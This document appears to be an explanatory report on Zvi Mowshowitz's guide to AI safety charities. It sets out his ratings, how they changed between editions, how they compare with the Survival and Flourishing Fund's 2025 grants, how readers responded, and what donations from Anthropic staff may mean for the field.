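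Timaeus works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. Mowshowitz likes that the field deals with something real, but fears that people will believe interpretability is all they need. He admits he is not great at judging papers, and relies partly on high praise from the researchers Evan Hubinger, John Wentworth and Vanessa Kosoy. Hubinger also advises Timaeus, so his praise is not independent. Mowshowitz also cites evidence that Timaeus has influenced research plans at leading AI companies.

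The Alignment in Complex Systems Research Group studies what happens when many AI agents and people interact. It helped to produce *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper about how people could lose influence step by step as AI takes over their roles in the economy, culture and government. Mowshowitz then ranked the group very highly in the SFF process, and he thinks it would now be an obvious mistake to leave it short of money.

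### Mathematical long shots

Agent foundations is mathematical research on how an ideal reasoning agent works. Today's leading systems are language models whose inner workings nobody fully understands, and Mowshowitz thinks humanity's chances would be better if the most powerful AI had a different design that was easier to direct. He thinks this research will probably not get far enough to matter, but that it is still worth trying because few people are working on it and success would be enormously valuable.

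He rates four such groups highly:

- **Orthogonal** is pursuing what he calls a long shot worth trying, although his sources are less enthusiastic than they once were.
- **Topos Institute** does mathematics that he thinks will likely amount to nothing, with a large possible benefit and very little possible harm. It now works with ARIA, a British government research funder.
- **Eisenstat Research** consists of two people doing research at MIRI, chiefly Sam Eisenstat. Mowshowitz backs it because of Eisenstat's previous work, and notes that its current money will last only a limited time.
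- **CORAL** is continuing a line of research by Vanessa Kosoy and Alex Appel that MIRI used to fund. Mowshowitz wants it to go on even if progress is slower than one might hope.

This reasoning could justify almost any cheap project with a grand aim. A donor needs some way to tell a small chance of success from no chance, and Mowshowitz mostly goes by the researchers' reputations and past work. He says he has no time to study CORAL's theory properly. He did analyse the work of Focal, a Carnegie Mellon University group that studies how AI agents might cooperate. It did not convince him, and he gave Focal a low rating, though he stressed that he was not at all confident in his analysis. Closer study might have lowered some of his high ratings too.

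He also worries that theorists may write papers that nobody reads or acts on, and that other work has become more urgent.

### Training new people

Mowshowitz doubts that AI safety needs many more talent funnels, the programmes that recruit and train people for the field. Many good organisations already lack money, so he questions preparing more people to work in them. He makes an exception for leaders and managers, who he thinks are in short supply everywhere, and would be very interested in a strong programme for them.

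Mowshowitz's support for programmes that develop talent depends on how much money is available. In 2021, when he had more money than good places to put it, he invited Emergent Ventures India, which gives small grants to promising people, to apply, and he funded it. By 2024 he saw plenty of talent and too few ways to use it. He became slightly more favourable to talent programmes in 2025, because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic may soon donate much more and AI companies may hire every strong safety researcher they can find. But a programme that sends people to those companies could also supply people who make AI more capable, so he prefers programmes that take care to avoid this.

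Among the talent funnels, Mowshowitz would start with AI Safety Camp, which has a high rating and needs less than $250,000. MATS, which pairs new safety researchers with mentors, has a medium rating and could use more than $2 million. He does not explain why he is more confident in the camp. He calls MATS very good and its recent recruits outstanding, but recommends it only to donors who specifically want to help researchers start out. He writes that the camp can achieve far more than its cost suggests and that everyone says it is great, though Oliver Habryka criticised the quality of its project leaders in early 2024. Habryka is one of the two leaders of Lightcone, Mowshowitz's first choice.

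He also likes a programme that pays academics small stipends to move into AI safety law. Universities already pay most of their salaries, so a stipend can redirect a career with little money.

Outside AI, his picks include Blueprint Biosecurity, which promotes better protective equipment against pandemics, and Emergent Ventures, through which the economist Tyler Cowen gives quick grants to ambitious people in almost any field.

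### What changed between the editions

The table compares Mowshowitz's 2024 ratings with those in the second edition.

| Organisation | Rating | 2024 | 2025 | His stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Funding needed | None | High | It received major funding, but has to raise money again |
| AI Futures Project | Funding needed | Medium | None | Private donations and an SFF grant cover the medium term |
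| SaferAI (AI safety standards, EU policy) | Confidence | High | Low | Its leader is leaving to start a company |
| Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | Confidence | Medium | High | The shifting landscape and what he has seen of its work |
| Alignment in Complex Systems | Confidence | Medium | High | *Gradual Disempowerment* and other good work |
| Transluce (tools for understanding and overseeing AI) | Confidence | Low | Medium | It grew to 14 people and now has a solid record |
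| Centre for Long-Term Resilience (UK policy) | Confidence | Medium | Low | Moderate demands, its size, and doubts about British influence |
| AI Risk Mitigation Fund | Confidence | Medium | High | Private conversations about its plans |
| Safe AI Forum (international conferences) | Confidence | Medium | Low | None given |

Mowshowitz lowered SaferAI's rating by two levels because its leader, Simeon Campos, left. In 2024, Mowshowitz had based his high rating largely on what he knew of Campos, including Campos's work behind the scenes. Donors who follow a rating like this may want to check that the same person is still in charge.

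PauseAI and the Center for AI Policy are missing from the 2025 list, and Mowshowitz does not say why. PauseAI was still active. A fundraising post, *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, put PauseAI's yearly budget at $440,000, its staff at three and its fundraising goal for 2026 at $1 million.

The Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for mandatory safety standards, had closed. Mowshowitz had given it a high rating in 2024 and praised its draft law as very thoughtful, though he thought the law would have covered too many smaller models. In 2025, Kraus announced in *AI Policy Weekly #77* that the center was shutting down for lack of funding after two years of advocacy, but that new donations might still revive it.

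Mowshowitz (2026) said in *Giving Tuesday* that he had not had time for a third edition in 2026, and instead gave a shorter update on his top picks, with a focus on Lightcone Commons. He also reprinted an appeal from his own group, Balsa Research, which had hired a full-time maritime policy analyst in Washington that May and hoped to raise $650,000.

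## How the guide compares with SFF's grants, and how donors responded

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to recommend $10 million to $20 million in its 2025 round, but it ultimately recommended $34.33 million for almost ninety applicants. Most of the excess came from the Freedom Track, the group of three to which Mowshowitz belonged. SFF had estimated that this track would direct $2 million to $4 million, but it directed $13.99 million, about four times as much as in 2024. The Main Track directed $14.97million, also above its estimate of $6 million to $12 million. The Fairness Track directed $1.8 million, slightly below its estimate.

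That works out at about $4.7 million per recommender on the Freedom Track, $2.5 million on the Main Track and $600,000 on the Fairness Track. Tallinn decides how much to defer to each recommender, so he apparently trusted the Freedom Track recommenders' judgement a great deal. SFF does not publish the split within a track, so Mowshowitz may have directed much more or much less than a third of his track's money.

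About $29 million of the total funded work on AI, and about $2.6 million funded biosecurity. The rest went to other causes, including fertility, longevity and forecasting. The split is approximate because several recipients work on more than one cause.

Recipients might not get all of this money, because about $9.7 million, or 28%, of it was in matching pledges. For example, $358,000 of the Effective Institutions Project's $378,000 was a pledge to add 25 cents for each dollar the project raised. To collect the full pledge, the project had to raise about $1.4 million by the end of March 2026.

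### The guide and the grants side by side

The table compares six of the grants with the confidence ratings in the guide.

| Organisation | From the Freedom Track | Total recommended | Confidence in the guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI | $1,561,000 | $1,607,000 | High |
| Principles of Intelligence (formerly PIBBSS) | $1,002,000 | $1,014,000 | Low |
| Alignment in Complex Systems | $689,000 | $706,000 | High |
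| Encode | $504,000 | $516,000 | High |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $26,000 | $1,311,000 | High |
| MATS | $0 | $289,000 | Medium |

MIRI, Alignment in Complex Systems and Encode fit a pattern in which Mowshowitz liked an organisation, funded it through SFF and then recommended it to his readers. The round as a whole fits this pattern only moderately well, because many of the other recommenders also favoured organisations that the guide rates high. These organisations received 56% of the Freedom Track's money, 42% of the Main Track's and 9% of the Fairness Track's.

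Principles of Intelligence runs fellowships for people new to AI safety research. Only MIRI received more from the Freedom Track, yet Mowshowitz has low confidence in Principles of Intelligence. He sees some successes but thinks it should have had bigger ones after so many attempts, and talent programmes were a low priority for him anyway. Most likely, at least one of the track's other two members, Nell Watson and a person who chose to remain anonymous, wanted to fund it.

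Lightcone is Mowshowitz's first choice, but his track gave it only $26,000, while the Main Track gave it $1,245,000. He had to recuse himself from an earlier SFF decision on Lightcone, so the small amount probably reflects conflict-of-interest rules and is weak evidence of his opinion.

A conflict of interest may also have shifted MIRI's money towards the Freedom Track. Malo Bourgon, who leads MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, were two of the six Main Track recommenders. If they abstained, as the rules require, only the other four could fund MIRI. The Main Track's $46,000 is therefore weak evidence that people outside Mowshowitz's group thought little of MIRI.

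The boost for accepting matching pledges distorted the amounts further. The two largest pledges of the round went to MIRI ($1,392,000) and Principles of Intelligence ($994,000), and nearly all the money for both came from the Freedom Track. The published totals don't show how much either would have received as an ordinary grant.

Treating the amounts as votes can also mislead because a recommender may give nothing to an organisation they admire. If one recommender fills an organisation's budget early, the others see little value in adding to it and spend their money elsewhere. The AI Futures Project received the largest recommendation of the round, $2,035,000, but only $361,000 of it came from the Freedom Track. A year earlier, Mowshowitz had wanted to fund its application more than any other.

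Recommenders also funded work outside their tracks' themes. Applicants could flag their work as relevant to freedom, and those that did received $11.82 million from all recommenders combined. Recommenders in the Freedom Track alone directed more than that, so at least $2.2 million of the track's money went to applicants who had not flagged their work. SFF warns that recommenders crossed the boundaries so often that the distinction between tracks means less than it seems to.

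### Two different questions

Even a full record of Mowshowitz's own SFF numbers would not match the guide, because in the guide he rates each organisation as a place for donations from outside SFF, after SFF has paid out its money. This is why the AI Futures Project can have a high confidence rating and no current need for funds.

Some organisations changed between the round and the guide, so a donor who looked only at the grants would have missed those changes. The Freedom Track recommended $307,000 for SaferAI, nearly all of what SaferAI received. SaferAI's leader later left, and Mowshowitz lowered his rating as a result.

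About half of the recipients have no entry in the guide. The guide does not mention Medronho, a project for which the Freedom Track recommended $527,000, more than it gave to Encode. It also omits the Centre for the Governance of AI, which received $756,000, although only $7,000 of that came from the Freedom Track. Mowshowitz does not explain either omission.

### Where more money would have gone

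The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) gives donors a better idea of what their next dollar would do. It shows which organisations would have received another $5 million or another $15 million under the recommenders' curves. For the first $5 million, SFF reused Tallinn's settings for how far to trust each recommender. Those settings did not cover the remaining $10 million, so SFF divided it among the recommenders in proportion to their weight in the actual round. SFF left out amounts that were below both $100,000 and a tenth of the organisation's request.

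SecureBio, a biosecurity group, would have received the most from the first $5 million, at $780,000. Next came Manifold for Charity, the organization behind the regranter Manifund, with $580,000, and then the International Association for Safe and Ethical Artificial Intelligence, with $360,000. Neither Manifold for Charity nor the association appears among the round's published grants. Mowshowitz has low confidence in the association only because he did not examine it closely, and other recommenders evidently had a higher opinion of it.

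If $15 million had been distributed, METR would have moved to the top, with $1,210,000 in total but only $220,000 of the first $5 million. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety would have risen similarly, from $90,000 to $840,000. Both could use a lot of money, but the recommenders wanted to fund other things first. Mowshowitz's advice fits this fairly well, since he recommends METR especially to donors with large sums to give.

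The list matches his preferences less closely for two of his other favourites, MIRI and Lightcone. If SFF had given out another $5 million, MIRI would have received only $30,000 and Lightcone nothing. If the extra amount had been $15 million, MIRI would have received $160,000, though the guide says MIRI could make good use of more than $2 million. Lightcone would have received at most $220,000. Some of that may have been for other people's projects, because Lightcone also receives money on their behalf and SFF often names only the charity that receives the money.

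The recommenders may have thought that these two had enough money after the round. But Mowshowitz's conflict of interest over Lightcone, and those of Bourgon and Soares over MIRI, would have lowered the simulated amounts as well as the actual grants. The curves also date from 2025, so they don't account for what an organisation has raised since.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund estimated that it would distribute $20 million to $40 million, including money for new rounds on climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It again gave the Freedom Track a budget of $2 million to $4 million, though the 2025 round gives applicants little reason to treat that as a limit. SFF expected to announce the main results in September and those of the new rounds by the end of November. The recommenders change from round to round, and new ones may take quite a different view of an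 organisation that did well in 2025.

### What readers did with the guide

The reader comments under the 2024 edition are mostly friendly, and several are useful. One reader could not afford charity on this scale but liked having a glossary of who does what in the field. Another wanted to give to Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting project, now the AI Futures Project, but could not find a website or a way to donate. Mowshowitz had forgotten to include the contact details and added them. He had also warned that Encode might not keep caring about the risk of extinction from AI. A third reader assured him that it does care, but he kept the warning in the second edition.

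Readers disagreed most sharply about Orthogonal, one of the agent foundations groups. One who hoped to work there someday backed the recommendation and vouched for its leaders. Another had once followed the group closely but lost interest after concluding that its members did not understand basic mathematics, such as expected value. Someone who had dealt with Orthogonal replied that it had improved a lot since then, and that its oddities were mostly private shorthand that made its work hard for outsiders to follow.

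The critic's charge is serious because research on rational decisions depends on expected value, which is an average weighted by probability. But the critic gave no example and admitted that the information was more than a year old. The defender gave no example of good work either, so a donor who can't judge the mathematics has only the word of strangers on both sides. Mowshowitz kept his high rating in 2025.

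People have also used the guide as a directory. In an EA Forum discussion about new medium-sized donors, a commenter suggested the Effective Institutions Project as an adviser and quoted the guide's entry on it. In the quoted passage, Mowshowitz says he has not reviewed the project's advice to donors, so it was a weak endorsement. The person asking had already heard of the project from someone else. The commenter also shared the guide's description of how to join SFF as a funder.

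None of this shows that the guide led to any donations. No one has published a total for donations it prompted, and no charity or donor appears to have credited it with a particular gift. The closest example is the reader who asked how to support Kokotajlo, but it is unclear whether they donated.

Such gifts would be hard to trace anyway, because the guide sends readers to each organisation's own donation page or email address. MIRI and Lightcone both raised more than $1 million from donors in campaigns that began around the time the guide appeared, but they also appealed to their own supporters, and SFF's matching gave people another reason to donate. SFF does ask anyone who makes a significant gift after reading its list of further opportunities to get in touch, to learn what difference the list makes.

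### Money from AI company staff

Mowshowitz expected that employees of OpenAI and Anthropic would soon be able to sell shares and give away large sums. The sums at Anthropic are now enormous, though most of the money has not yet reached charities.

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. According to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026), about half of its staff take part in a donation programme in which the company matches the shares they pledge. The company adds three shares for each one that longer-serving employees give, and one for each that newer employees give. TechCrunch estimated that staff had pledged about $23 billion in shares, which the company would match with about $53 billion more. These values rise and fall with the share price. SFF's entire 2025 round equals about 0.15% of the staff pledges alone.

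The donations will take longer to reach charities than "soon" might suggest. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027. Some of the shares will then go into donor-advised funds, accounts that let donors donate now and choose the charities later. These accounts have no minimum yearly payout, so charities may wait much longer.

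The seven co-founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. Canelakes found that Anthropic describes these promises in its filing as voluntary and revocable. Anthropic itself has also put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund, but Olson (2026) reported in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the fund's shares will not pay for lobbying or political giving. That would exclude much of the political work Mowshowitz values most.

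Anthropic pays for some political work directly. In 2026 it gave $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for safeguards on AI. This was more than SFF recommended for all its applicants combined in 2025.

There is much less evidence about OpenAI's employees. A widely shared estimate by Nan Ransohoff, who works at the payments company Stripe, put the new giving at about $37 billion a year. Kling (2026), in *Nonprofit Links, 6/23/2026*, quotes the three sources of this giving as the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees, which leaves out OpenAI's staff. The foundation owns about a quarter of OpenAI, but Mowshowitz's forecast never included its money.

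It is also unclear how much of the Anthropic money will go to AI safety. Pollard describes global health and animal welfare charities competing for it, and the philosopher Peter Singer sees it as a rare chance to reduce extreme poverty. Even a small share would transform the field the guide covers, where many organisations could be fully funded with less than $2 million.

Lightcone Commons now lets new donors who want help choosing use a version of SFF's method without joining SFF. It developed from software used to distribute more than $100 million, mostly through SFF. Funders can read the applications and simulate where their money would go. They pay a 5% fee on each grant, with three percentage points going to Lightcone and two to the evaluators.
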